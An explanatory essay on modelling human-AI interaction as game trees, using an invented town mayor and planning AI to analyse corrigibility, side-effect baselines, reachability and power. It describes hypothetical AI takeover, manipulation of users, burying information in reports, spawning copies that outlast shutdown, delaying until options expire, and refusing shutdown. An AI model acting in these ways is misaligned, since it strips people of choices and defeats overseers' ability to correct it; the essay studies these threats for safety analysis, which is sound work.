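# Modelling human-AI interaction as a game tree: will the AI empower people, disempower them or hand over control?

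## The question and the parts of a game tree

A game tree, also called an extensive-form game, is a diagram of a situation in which players move in turn until play reaches an end point. In game theory textbooks, the players may be chess players, rival firms or armies. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, one player is a person and the other is an AI. In 2020, AI safety researcher Alex Turner used such a tree to ask whether an AI, once people switch it on, will get in their way and fight them "all the way down the game tree". The AI could instead bring new outcomes within people's reach, or do its part and then let them make the remaining choices. A game tree helps to distinguish these cases because it shows which moves remain open to each player.

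Turner's smallest tree has three possible outcomes: pancakes, donuts and dogs. A person moves first and chooses "on" or "off". After "off" the AI never acts, and the person picks donuts or dogs. After "on" the AI picks pancakes, donuts or dogs, and the game ends there.

```
person --- off --- person --- donuts
   |                  |------ dogs
   |
   |------ on ---- AI ------- pancakes
                   |--------- donuts
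                   |--------- dogs
```

The person cannot get pancakes without the AI, which is the one reason in this tree to switch it on.

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, builds a game from four ingredients: the players, the complete sequences of moves, a rule that assigns a player to each point where a move is made, and each player's preferences over the complete sequences. The donuts tree has five complete sequences, and each ends in a leaf, an end point that stands for one way things can turn out. The person has two decision points (at the start and after "off") and the AI has one. Dogs is the result at two leaves, once by the person's choice and once by the AI's. A modeller who thinks that only the result matters writes the same number on both, but the mathematics also allows different numbers for people who care about having chosen for themselves.

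Those numbers come from a payoff function, a rule that represents a goal by giving every leaf a number. For example, a person might give 2 to dogs, 1 to donuts and 0 to pancakes, while an AI gives 1 to pancakes and 0 to everything else. Saying that this AI "prefers" pancakes doesn't imply anything about its inner life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility in 1938 as whatever a player's behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. By this definition, a bee or a company can also have a payoff function.

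A policy specifies what a player would do at each of its decision points (game theorists call this a "strategy"). The AI has three policies here, one for each outcome it can pick. The person has four, because a policy must cover even the decision points that its own earlier choices rule out. For example, "on, and dogs if I had left it off" is a different policy from "on, and donuts if I had left it off". Osborne concedes that "strategy" is an odd word for a plan that includes choices at points play never reaches. Those choices still matter, because someone deciding whether to press the switch needs to know what the AI would do after "on", even if nobody ever presses it.

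### Solving the tree from its leaves

Backward induction is the standard way to predict play. The solver begins with the last choices, works out the best move at each, and carries the results back towards the start. Dividing the tree into subgames helps. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after some sequence of moves. The donuts tree has three subgames: the part after "off", the part after "on", and the whole game.

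After "off", the person compares 2 for dogs with 1 for donuts and picks dogs. After "on", the AI compares 1 for pancakes with 0 for anything else and picks pancakes. The solver can replace each of these subgames with its result. "Off" is worth 2 to the person and "on" is worth 0, so the person leaves the AI off and gets dogs.

The resulting pair of policies (the person's "off, then dogs" and the AI's "pancakes if on") is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better in any subgame by switching policies while the other player's policy stays fixed. The more familiar Nash equilibrium requires this only of the game as a whole. Writing the donuts tree as a payoff table shows why the difference matters. Each cell lists the person's payoff first and the AI's second.

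| Person's policy | AI: pancakes if on | AI: donuts if on | AI: dogs if on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, then dogs | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Off, then donuts | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| On (dogs if off) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| On (donuts if off) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

All three cells of the top row are Nash equilibria. While the person leaves the AI off, the AI's policy makes no difference to anyone, so the AI has no reason to change it. In the top right cell, the AI's policy is to deliver dogs if switched on. A person who believed this would think the switch harmless, since "on" and "off" would both bring dogs. But this AI gets 1 from pancakes and 0 from dogs, so once switched on it would do better to pick pancakes. Backward induction rules out this cell because it checks the AI's choice in the subgame after "on", even if play never gets there. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium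 Points in Extensive Games* notes that Reinhard Selten introduced the stricter concept to exclude plans that no player would carry out if play reached that part of the game.

### What the payoff table hides

When the table is read as a game of simultaneous moves, it doesn't show that the person moves first, that "off" leaves the AI with no move, or that "on" leaves the person with no further move. A reader can partly guess this from the repeated numbers, but the same table could describe a game in which both players write down their choices and reveal them together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a table is best thought of as representing a set of trees, and conclusions drawn from it are unreliable wherever the order of play matters.

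The order of moves affects the outcome in some games but not others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does, so the outcome is the same whether they choose together or in turn. Order does matter in Osborne's entry game, where a challenger decides whether to enter a market and, if it enters, the incumbent either fights or gives way. The challenger gets 2 if it enters and the incumbent gives way, 1 if it stays out and 0 if there is a fight; the incumbent gets 1, 2 and 0 in the same cases. When the challenger moves first, backward induction predicts that it will enter, because the incumbent would then do better by giving way than by fighting, so an earlier threat to fight isn't credible. If the incumbent could commit to fighting before the challenger chose, the challenger would stay out and the incumbent would get 2.

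A player can also gain by destroying one of its own options. In an exercise by Osborne, an army holds an island with a bridge to its mainland, and a fight is the worst result for both sides. The army would retreat over the bridge if attacked, so the enemy attacks. If the army burns the bridge first, it would have to fight, so the enemy stays away. When a person faces an AI, it is therefore worth checking which later moves each move removes, and whether those moves belonged to the person or the AI.

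### Chance moves and hidden information

So far, both players know everything that has happened when they choose. People who switch on an AI seldom know that much, and a tree needs two more parts to represent their position. One is the chance move. The textbook section *Extensive Form of a Game* defines this as a point in the tree where "nature" picks the branch, each with a stated probability. The value of such a point to a player is the average value of the branches that follow, weighted by those probabilities.

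The other part is the information set, a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart. The player must make the same choice at all of them. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that uses an AI system to hire. Chance makes an applicant hard-working or lazy, and the applicant decides whether to go to university. The system sees whether the applicant has a degree, but not whether they are hard-working. It therefore has four decision points in two information sets, one for graduates and one for everybody else. Clock time does not matter here. If one firm settles its marketing plan months before a rival but the rival never learns of it, their moves count as simultaneous.

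Both parts can be added to the donuts tree. Chance moves first: with probability *p* training produces an AI that picks dogs, and otherwise it produces one that picks pancakes. The person cannot see which. This time the person values pancakes at 2, donuts at 1 and dogs at 0. Leaving the AI off is worth 1, since the person then takes donuts. Switching it on is worth an average of 2 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, or 2 − 2*p*, which is better than leaving it off when *p* is below one half. The average is 1.6 at *p* = 0.2 and only 0.6 at *p* = 0.7. For the dog lover of the earlier tree, switching the AI on would be worth 2*p* and leaving it off a certain 2, so switching it on is worse unless *p* is 1. These calculations use the sizes of the payoffs, whereas the earlier solution needed only their order.

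Plain backward induction requires a finite game in which players can see all earlier moves and every choice has a single best answer. If the AI's payoffs for pancakes and dogs are equal, the method cannot determine which the AI will pick. Osborne's remedy is to follow each possibility separately. When the pancake lover faces this indifferent AI and there is no chance move, this produces two solutions, with no basis in the theory for selecting one. The person switches the AI on and gets pancakes in the first, and leaves it off and settles for donuts in the second.

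It is unclear what players should think when a prediction made by backward induction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in which, by backward induction, the first player should end the game at once. This conclusion depends on what the second player would do if the game continued. But if it did continue, the second player would have just seen the first do something the analysis ruled out, and would have little reason to keep trusting the analysis. Selten's answer was to suppose that players occasionally make mistakes, as if their hands trembled. If the other player is an AI, an unexpected move could also mean that the modeller wrote down the wrong payoff function for it.

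### Corrigible does not mean beneficial

One response to the worry that an AI will fight people later in the game tree is to build one that they can always correct. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates when its makers step in to correct it, even though a rational agent would ordinarily have reasons to resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the four conditions in their account. The AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

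Later definitions are narrower and differ from one another. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies the word to goals, which are corrigible if they allow changes that people request through designated channels. In the plain sense, which Turner used, a corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate them. Both conditions are necessary, because an AI that accepts correction could still manipulate people into making the corrections it prefers, and an honest AI could still refuse to be shut down.

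The donuts tree can't represent corrigibility because the AI's pick ends the game, so the person never gets a turn to correct anything. A modeller who wants to study corrigibility has to add a decision point for the person below the AI's move.

Even with that point added, a corrigible AI can still be harmful. Turner's example is an AI that hurts one person at random each day and otherwise does nothing. It doesn't stop anyone from modifying it or shutting it off, so it is corrigible, but it is plainly bad. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reports a proof that net benefit and corrigibility are logically independent, so neither guarantees the other. The paper's design secures both only if we assume the humans are at least mildly vigilant. That condition seems right, because a working off switch limits the harm from Turner's AI only if somebody notices the injuries and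 uses it.

### What the AI does, and what it would choose

Turner's analysis gives the harmful AI a policy but no stated goal, and the policy is enough to work out how switching the AI on affects people. In the donuts tree, an AI that always picks pancakes gives the pancake lover 2, compared with 1 for "off", and gives the dog lover 0, compared with 2 for "off". Neither comparison uses a payoff for the AI. Hammond and colleagues describe the formal step for influence diagrams, a more compact way of drawing games. Once the modeller fixes a player's policy, that player's decisions become chance moves, which leaves a decision problem for one person. To test for non-obstruction, the modeller repeats the comparison for many goals the person might have and checks whether switching the AI on leaves the person worse off for any of them.

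Unlike working from a known policy, predicting which policy an AI would choose requires assuming a goal for the AI. Backward induction predicted pancakes after "on" only because the AI's payoff function assigned 1 to pancakes. If it assigned the 1 to dogs instead, the dog lover would have nothing to fear from the switch. The modeller must also make assumptions about how well the AI pursues its goal and what it knows. In the off-switch game, that includes how sure it is of what people want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, payoffs in any application should rest on sound empirical evidence, but such evidence is hard to get for a goal that emerged from training. Working from a known policy avoids that difficulty, but testers can observe what an AI does only at the decision points that play reaches, and its policy also covers the others.

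## Drawing the tree: the baseline and the AI's moves

The donuts tree gave the AI one choice and left the person nothing to do afterwards. A tree that can separate helping people from overruling them needs more branches. Take an invented town that owns an empty plot of land, where the mayor can build a park or a school. She can also switch on an AI planning system, which then makes one of four moves:

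- It empowers her by winning outside money for a hospital, and she chooses between all three buildings.
- It hands over control by doing the survey and the paperwork, and she chooses between the park and the school.
- It disempowers her by obtaining a planning permission that allows only a school.
- It takes over by signing a binding contract for a data centre.

```
mayor --- off --- mayor --- park
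  |                 |------ school
  |
  |------ on ---- AI --- empower ------ mayor --- park
                   |                      |------ school
                   |                      |------ hospital
                   |---- hand over ---- mayor --- park
                   |                      |------ school
                   |---- disempower --- mayor --- school
                   |---- take over -------------- data centre
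```

The tree has nine leaves but only four different outcomes. Each AI move changes which of them the mayor can still reach.

| Branch | Outcomes still reachable | Change from "off" |
|---|---|---|
| Off | park, school | |
| On, AI empowers | park, school, hospital | gains the hospital |
| On, AI hands over | park, school | none |
| On, AI disempowers | school | loses the park |
| On, AI takes over | data centre | loses the park and the school |

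The number of outcomes left doesn't distinguish disempowering from taking over, because both leave exactly one. A mayor who already wanted a school loses nothing when the AI rules out the park, but she loses out when it signs the contract for the data centre.

The mayor moves first here because the question is whether switching the AI on makes her worse off, and that requires a branch where the AI stays off for comparison. If the town had already used the AI for years to run its budget, the AI's earlier moves would come at the top of the tree, and the mayor would choose between keeping it and shutting it down. Shutting it down might not restore the options she had before the town installed it. If someone else controls the switch, such as a supplier who turns the AI on in a software update, the mayor can't choose between "on" and "off", but the modeller can still compare how she fares in the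 two branches.

### What "off" means

The "off" branch is the baseline, and the modeller has to decide what happens in it. Researchers who try to train AI systems to avoid side effects also have to choose a baseline to measure those effects against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

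One baseline is the starting state, which for the town is the empty plot. This works badly because other people also change the world. In one of the simulations, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If designers penalise the AI for making the starting state unreachable, it takes the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the dish once it is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. An AI with the same penalty would have a reason to stop the mayor from building her park. The 2023 review *Low impact agency* sets this baseline aside on the grounds that so much stagnation is undesirable in the real world.

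A second baseline is inaction, meaning what would have happened if the AI had done nothing from the start. Turner's "off" is an inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish between an AI that nobody ever switches on and one that runs but stays idle, and they use the second. The difference could matter to the town, because a mayor who has switched the AI on might put off her decision while she waits for advice that never comes. In the town tree, "off" means she never switches it on.

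Inaction also has a problem, called offsetting. In another simulation, a vase travels along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The AI earns a reward for taking it off. But the vase would have broken without the AI, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the AI puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The town's AI could similarly win the money for the hospital and then cancel it before the mayor chooses. She would have lost nothing compared with "off", since she would still have the park and the school.

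The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each AI move with doing nothing at that moment. By this standard, cancelling the money is a loss, because the mayor had three options just before. Looking only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. When an AI puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, so Krakovna and colleagues run both versions of the world forward with an idle AI and compare what follows. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always harmless. An AI that stopped halfway through draining the plot might flood the neighbours. The same paper also separates cases where offsetting is undesirable from cases where people want it. An AI that takes down a fence to survey the plot, for instance, should put it up again.

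"Never switched on" seems the right baseline for deciding whether to press the switch, with the stepwise comparison as an extra check on moves inside the "on" branch. Interference and offsetting are bad incentives that appear when designers build a baseline into the AI's reward. Turner uses his baseline only to describe a policy's effects from outside, and the AI needs no information about the comparison.

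The baseline can still give odd results, and Turner named two. Suppose that switching on a friendly AI happens to set off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents. The AI then counts as obstructive, although nothing in its design was hostile. Or suppose that without this AI, an unfriendly one would soon kill everybody. If this AI kills everybody first, it counts as non-obstructive, because nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed off. Both results come from judging an AI by what happens and not by what it was trying to do. The first is defensible, since switching on that AI was a disaster, but the second is harder to accept, because almost anything an AI does counts as non-obstructive if the baseline is bad enough.

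A commenter on Turner's essay pointed out a stranger problem. When an AI fails to start, people often reboot it and try again. If the mayor would respond to "off" by switching on a nearly identical system, the baseline also contains an AI, and if that one failed she would try another, and so on. Suppose each of these systems gets permission for a school only. Then "off" also ends with only a school, so an AI that rules out the park seems to leave her no worse off. The regress stops only when she gives up and builds something herself.

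Turner replied that "off" should mean what people would reasonably do with their own power, and he suggested limiting the comparison to a period of perhaps a month. In the essay he had mentioned a year, so that the comparison ends before another powerful AI changes the world. The limit also deals with the doomed world if the doom comes after the period ends. It doesn't help with a bomb that goes off within minutes, and it hides slow harms. A month might be long enough for the mayor to choose a building but too short for her to discover that the hospital money came with conditions. It seems sensible to fix the period before calculating results, then try a longer one to see whether the verdict changes. Joe Collman's separate critique of the baseline is that people's prospects without the AI already differ sharply from goal to goal.

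The "off" branch can also have too few options. If the mayor could raise the hospital money herself with two years of work, the hospital belongs under "off" as well, unless the comparison covers a shorter period. If the hospital is left out, the AI gets credit for creating an option when it only saved her time.

### Reachable outcomes and two kinds of power

Krakovna and colleagues also propose a way to score what an AI takes away, which they call relative reachability. For each state of the world *s*, it compares how reachable the state is from the baseline with how reachable it is now, ignores any gain, and averages the losses:

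*d* = (1/*n*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

Here *n* is the number of states, and *R* ranges from 0 for a state that is out of reach to 1 for a state that is certainly reachable. The same formula applies to the town's four outcomes if *R* stands for what the mayor can reach. Empowering her and handing over control both score 0. Disempowering her scores 1/4, because she loses the park, and taking over scores 2/4, because she loses the park and the school.

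Ignoring gains makes a large difference. A related measure by Turner and colleagues counts changes in both directions, so with one goal for each building, it would give empowering the mayor 1/4, the same score as disempowering her. That might suit a designer who wants an AI to change as little as possible, but it can't show whether an AI gets in people's way.

Unlike the town version, the original formula by Krakovna and colleagues also measures which states the AI itself could still bring about. If an AI seized the plot and left it empty, it could still build a park there, so the original formula would show no loss. The town version would show a loss because the mayor could no longer build one.

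In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do things they would not otherwise do. The leaves the mayor can reach capture only the mayor's power-to.

Bales uses the distinction to rebut a quick argument about AI takeover. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that one party's power comes at another's expense, and that people will therefore lose it. But the reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, and a gain in power-to need not leave anyone else worse off. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and other people gain from better health. Similarly, in the empowering branch of the town tree, the AI achieves something and the mayor ends up with more options. Bales adds that gaining power-to can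 still hurt others when a resource is scarce. The town's plot has room for only one building, so a data centre there would rule out any other use.

Power-over is harder to detect from the tree's leaves. Suppose the AI leaves the park, the school and the hospital open but is so persuasive that every mayor ends up building a park, whatever she wanted beforehand. The same outcomes are still reachable. Turner's example is a shopping assistant whose users all buy blue shoes, whatever shoes they would have liked. To detect such manipulation, the modeller has to work out what the mayor would choose under each goal she might have, as well as what she could choose. Bales reserves the word "domination" for power-over that is illegitimate, which excludes, for example, a sports coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit.

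Some philosophers also count power that nobody uses. On a view that Bales takes from Philip Pettit, being able to control people is enough to have power over them. An AI that always hands over control lets the mayor choose the park or the school, so the mayor loses nothing compared with "off". But the AI could still have signed the contract for the data centre. A reader who shares Pettit's concern should look at the AI's list of moves, which includes the contract, as well as the outcomes open to the mayor.

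### Moves that modellers leave out

That list should contain everything the AI can do, including moves its makers never intended. Delay is easy to forget because it looks like the absence of a move. Suppose the park depends on a grant that expires in June. If the AI keeps asking for another month of study until the grant expires, the mayor has only the school left. In a tree with no "delay" move, the modeller would probably record this AI as handing over control. Leaving out delay can also make an AI look less useful than it is, because waiting may be the most helpful thing it can do when the mayor needs time to consult residents.

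Speed causes the reverse problem. Turner noted that an AI might act too fast for people to correct it, even if it isn't inclined to resist them. A modeller who gives the mayor a "correct the AI" move after the AI's move is assuming that the mayor will act before the contract is binding.

Modellers also often leave out moves in which the AI creates other agents. The AI might start a copy of itself, or instruct another company's system to bid for the plot. If the tree omits that move, shutting down the original AI seems to end its influence, when in fact the copy keeps bidding. Modellers can fix this by giving the new agent its own decision points, which is manageable for one copy but much harder with several AIs acting at once.

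### Information, chance and where to stop

In the tree as drawn, the mayor can always tell what the AI has done. Suppose instead that she can't tell whether it has won the hospital money. The modeller then has to put the mayor's decision points after "empower" and "hand over" into one information set. Points in the same information set must offer the same moves, or she could tell them apart by the moves available. But she has three moves after "empower" and two after "hand over". The modeller can fix this by adding an "order a hospital" move after "hand over", where the order fails and the plot stays empty. The mayor will now order the hospital only if she thinks the money is likely enough to be there. An AI that empowers her without telling her therefore gives her less than the table of reachable outcomes suggests.

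A chance move for the result of training belongs above the AI's decision, as in the donuts tree, and one for whether the hospital money comes through belongs below it. Reachability then becomes a probability. When time doesn't matter, Krakovna and colleagues define it as the highest probability of ever getting to a state, so if the money has a 60% chance of coming through, the hospital's reachability is 0.6. Events that could happen with or without the AI belong in both branches. If a flood has a 10% chance of ruining the plot and the modeller includes it only under "on", even an AI that hands over control seems to cut the chance of getting a park from 1 to 0.9.

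The town tree stops when somebody commits to a building. That is reasonable if the AI's work ends there. If the AI stays on, it could later turn the park into a car park, and a leaf labelled "park" would not show this. Turner accepts that, strictly, non-obstruction should hold throughout the "on" part of the tree, not only at the switch.

But the time needed to build a tree grows quickly as the tree gets longer. *Game of Thought* (2026) studies a guessing game in which one player picks an item and the other asks questions to identify it, with a language model proposing the questions and answers. Building the full tree for 25 items took five to six hours and produced 3,763 information sets. The method therefore builds only part of the tree at a time and estimates how many more questions the player will need after each cut-off branch. A modeller can cut the town tree short in the same way,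 but the estimate has to reflect who controls the plot from then on. Otherwise a park that the mayor controls and a park that the AI could demolish next year will get the same estimate.

### Software for building trees

Pen and paper are enough for the town's tree. For larger trees, modellers can use Gambit, a free package for building and solving finite games, which the Gambit Project has developed since the mid-1980s. The project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026) explains how to build a tree in Python. The modeller names the players, starts from a single point, attaches a move with its possible actions, and repeats this at the end of each new branch before adding payoffs to the leaves. Attaching one move to several points at once puts those points in the same information set.

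One of the manual's worked examples has much the same structure as the donuts tree. A buyer can walk away, which gives both players 0, or trust a seller. If the seller honours the trust, both get 1. If the seller abuses it, the seller gets 2 and the buyer gets −1. The seller would therefore abuse the trust, so the buyer walks away.

Two of Gambit's default settings can make a tree wrong without producing an error message. A leaf with no stated payoffs counts as 0 for every player, and the branches of a chance move get equal probabilities unless the modeller changes them. Forgetting to enter the data centre's −5 would make a takeover look much milder than intended, and forgetting to set the chance of hospital money at 60% would leave it at 50%. These mistakes are easier to catch once the tree is drawn, and the Gambit Project's *Welcome to GTDraw* introduces a tool for drawing it.

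Language models can help build the tree. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) presents GameInterpreter, which turns a verbal description of a game into Gambit code in two stages. The language model first identifies the information sets, guided by three worked examples, and then writes the code for the whole tree. If the code doesn't run, the program sends the error message back to the model for correction, up to three times.

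Deng and colleagues tested this on 18 games, with five attempts at each, and checked the resulting trees by hand. The best of their three models, GPT-4o, produced at least one correct tree for every game. All five attempts were correct for each of the seven games in which players see every earlier move, but for only four of the 11 with hidden information. Without the first stage, GPT-4o produced at least one correct tree for only two of those 11. The full method also handled 112 descriptions from another research team, nearly all of small simultaneous games, and needed a second attempt for only ten.

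The largest of the 18 games was a simplified form of poker with 25 decision points and 30 leaves, so the town tree is well within the range of the test. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. But error messages only show that code fails to run, so they can't show that a tree lacks a move.

Later projects convert written rules into playable programs. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes Python code that a planning program uses to list the legal moves and search ahead. This works only if the code is correct. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 360 simulated games built from descriptions on Wikipedia. All of these games come with rules, but nobody has a rulebook for what a planning AI might do with a plot of land, so the modeller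 has to write the list of moves, which is the hard part of the job.

Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, have language models propose the moves as well. Their system, which uses GPT-5 by default, assigns a role to each player and asks for one to three actions at every decision point, down to a set depth. A separate model then scores the leaves, and ordinary code solves the tree by backward induction. The town's AI has four moves, so the tree would omit at least one. The system also prevents repeated actions along the same path, which excludes an AI that delays repeatedly. A modeller would have to add such moves by hand. Pehlke and Jansen compared 100 runs of their software with a study by human experts, but those runs tested a different component, which maps how factors in a problem influence one another, so there is no comparable success rate for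 the game trees.

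## Writing goals as payoffs on the leaves

The town tree shows which buildings the mayor can still get after each AI move, but not how much she would mind losing one. That depends on her goal, which the modeller writes as a payoff function. If she cares only about what ends up on the plot, one real number for each of the four outcomes describes her goal completely. Here are four goals she might have:

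| Goal | Park | School | Hospital | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park goal | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| School goal | 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Hospital goal | 4 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Computing goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

A mayor with the park goal most wants a park and prefers a hospital to a school. A mayor with the computing goal wants the data centre far more than anything else.

### What the numbers mean

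If the mayor always gets the building she picks, only the order of the numbers matters. Replacing the park goal's 10, 4, 6, 0 with 100, 2, 3, 1 would not change any of her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls numbers that only rank the options an ordinal utility function. With finitely many options, such a function exists exactly when a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that she can compare every pair of options. Transitive means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.

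When outcomes depend on chance, ranking them isn't enough to determine the best choice. Suppose a mayor with the park goal must choose between two coin tosses, one for a park or a data centre and the other for a hospital or a school. Both tosses have an average payoff of 5. Raising the park's payoff from 10 to 20 doesn't change the ranking, but it raises the first toss's average to 10, which makes that toss look much better. To use averages, the modeller therefore needs payoffs that show how strongly the mayor prefers one outcome to another, as well as which one the mayor prefers.

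Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed getting those sizes from choices between lotteries. The modeller offers the mayor either a hospital for certain or a lottery between her best outcome, the park, and her worst, the data centre. If she is indifferent when the park's chance is 60%, the hospital is 60% of the way up her scale, which is 6 if the data centre is 0 and the park is 10. The computing goal's scale runs from 1 for the park to 10 for the data centre. Its 2 for a school means that, with this goal, she would be indifferent between a school for certain and a lottery with a one-in-nine chance of a data centre and a park otherwise.

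Von Neumann and Morgenstern also worked out when this method gives consistent answers. Besides completeness and transitivity, their theorem needs two conditions:

- **Continuity:** if the hospital ranks between the park and the data centre, some lottery between those two is exactly as good as the hospital.
- **Independence:** if she likes the hospital at least as much as the school, she also likes a 50% chance of the hospital at least as much as a 50% chance of the school, provided the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases.

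A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a payoff function for which she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher average payoff.

People often break the independence condition. In a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people take $2,400 for certain over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each side, so no payoff function fits both choices. A mayor who feels this way about certainty would value a guaranteed school more than the averages in the table suggest.

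### Why the numbers don't compare across goals

The theorem doesn't fix a scale, so the modeller can multiply all of a goal's payoffs by any positive number and add any constant without changing the goal. The park goal's payoffs could just as well be 21, 9, 13 and 1. So the 10 for a park under the park goal and the 10 for a school under the school goal don't represent equal amounts of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about two people who rank three holidays the same way and would accept the same lotteries over them. The best holiday might be a dream come true for one of them and only the least bad option for the other.

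This matters when the modeller averages over goals, but not when they compare "on" with "off" for one goal at a time, as the test for non-obstruction does. With equal weight on the four goals, a park averages 4.5, a school 5.25, a hospital 6 and a data centre 2.5. Multiplying the computing goal's payoffs by ten leaves that goal unchanged, but it raises the data centre's average to 25 and the hospital's to only 12.75, so the data centre goes from the worst building to the best. An average therefore needs a further assumption about scale. The table gives each goal's best outcome a 10 by convention, and a modeller could not discover that scale by asking the mayor about lotteries.

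A simpler kind of goal makes the convention explicit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) treats a goal as a set of states that the person would count as success. Any state in the set scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so the average payoff is the probability of success, and no goal can outweigh the others through huge payoffs. The park goal becomes 1, 0, 0, 0. A mayor who only wants to keep the data centre out has the goal 1, 1, 1, 0. The park goal no longer includes her preference for a hospital over a school. Counting success equally for every goal, whether the mayor would be mildly pleased or overjoyed, is also still an assumption.

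### What the person would do, and what she can expect

Turner works with a set *S* of goals that a person might have, without assuming that anyone knows the mayor's goal. For the town, *S* contains the four goals in the table. A human policy function, written pol(*P*), gives the policy the person would follow if her goal were *P*. After "off", pol(park goal) builds a park. The other three goals lead to a school, because a school is the better of the two available buildings even for someone who wants a hospital or a data centre.

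Attainable utility is the payoff she can expect for goal *P* from a point *s* in the tree, given the AI's policy π. Turner attaches *P* and pol(*P*) to the letter *V* as small indices. On one line, the definition is:

*V*(*s* | *P*, pol(*P*), π) = Σ Pr(leaf | *s*, pol(*P*), π) × *P*(leaf)

The sum runs over all the leaves. Pr is the probability of ending at a leaf when play starts from *s* and both sides follow their policies, and *P*(leaf) is the payoff at that leaf.

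Under the hospital goal, suppose the AI always applies for the hospital money and has a 60% chance of getting it. If the money comes, the mayor builds a hospital, with a payoff of 10. Otherwise, she chooses a school (payoff 5) over a park (payoff 4). Her attainable utility at "on" is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. At "off" it is 5, because the school is her best option. If the money were certain, as in the original tree, the value at "on" would be 10.

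That calculation assumes the mayor always picks the best option. Turner's example of pol is a person's best plan for painting walls blue, but a realistic pol includes people's mistakes and habits. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model, a person acts out of habit with some probability and otherwise chooses deliberately but imperfectly, with better options more likely. Suppose the mayor builds a park out of habit 20% of the time and otherwise picks the best option. With the hospital money certain, her attainable utility for the hospital goal falls from 10 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

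The modeller also has to decide what the mayor believes about the AI. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), people can't observe the AI's policy, so they adapt to what the AI has done so far rather than responding perfectly to its policy. In the 2025 version, people expect the worst action that the AI hasn't ruled out by a commitment. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, and they don't claim that it is realistic. For someone who wants to know how an AI affects an actual mayor, even a rough prediction of her behaviour is a better choice.

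The analysis depends heavily on getting pol right. Turner observed that if people were superintelligent themselves, switching on a superintelligent AI that wanted only paperclips might not change much for them. Collman worried that if the analysis credits people with more skill than they have, an AI can pass the test and still do them great harm. For example, an AI might win the hospital money but bury the offer on page 600 of a planning report. A mayor who reads everything gets 10 for the hospital goal, while one who misses the offer builds a school and gets 5. Nobody can fully check pol by observing the mayor, because she has only one goal at a time and pol must also cover the goals she doesn't have.

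### Why only the person's policy depends on the goal

In the formula, pol(*P*) changes with the goal but π does not. The mayor knows what she wants and can act on it. The AI has no direct access to her goal, and its developers settled on a single policy for it before anyone pressed the switch. If the modeller let π vary with *P*, they would be assuming that the AI already knows what she wants, which is in doubt.

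The AI can still respond to what she says and does. If the modeller adds a move where the mayor tells the AI which building she prefers, a single policy such as "prepare whatever she asks for" leads to a park under one goal and a school under another. Her goal then affects the outcome through her moves. If the AI always signs the data centre contract, her goal no longer affects the outcome, and all four goals lead to the same building. Turner made this point about the donuts tree, where the outcome after "on" carries no information about what the person wanted.

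### Goals about how things happen

A mayor may want a school but hate having the AI force it on her. The table can't represent this because it has only one number per building, but payoffs on the leaves can. School appears on four leaves, so the modeller could put 7 on the leaf where the AI disempowers her and 10 on the other three. This works because each leaf is reached by exactly one path. If the modeller merges leaves that share an outcome, the payoffs can no longer depend on how that outcome was reached. They also can't depend on a step that the tree omits, such as whether residents had a vote. Turner conceded that payoffs on leaves can be more or less fine-grained than one would like, and said he used such games for conceptual simplicity.

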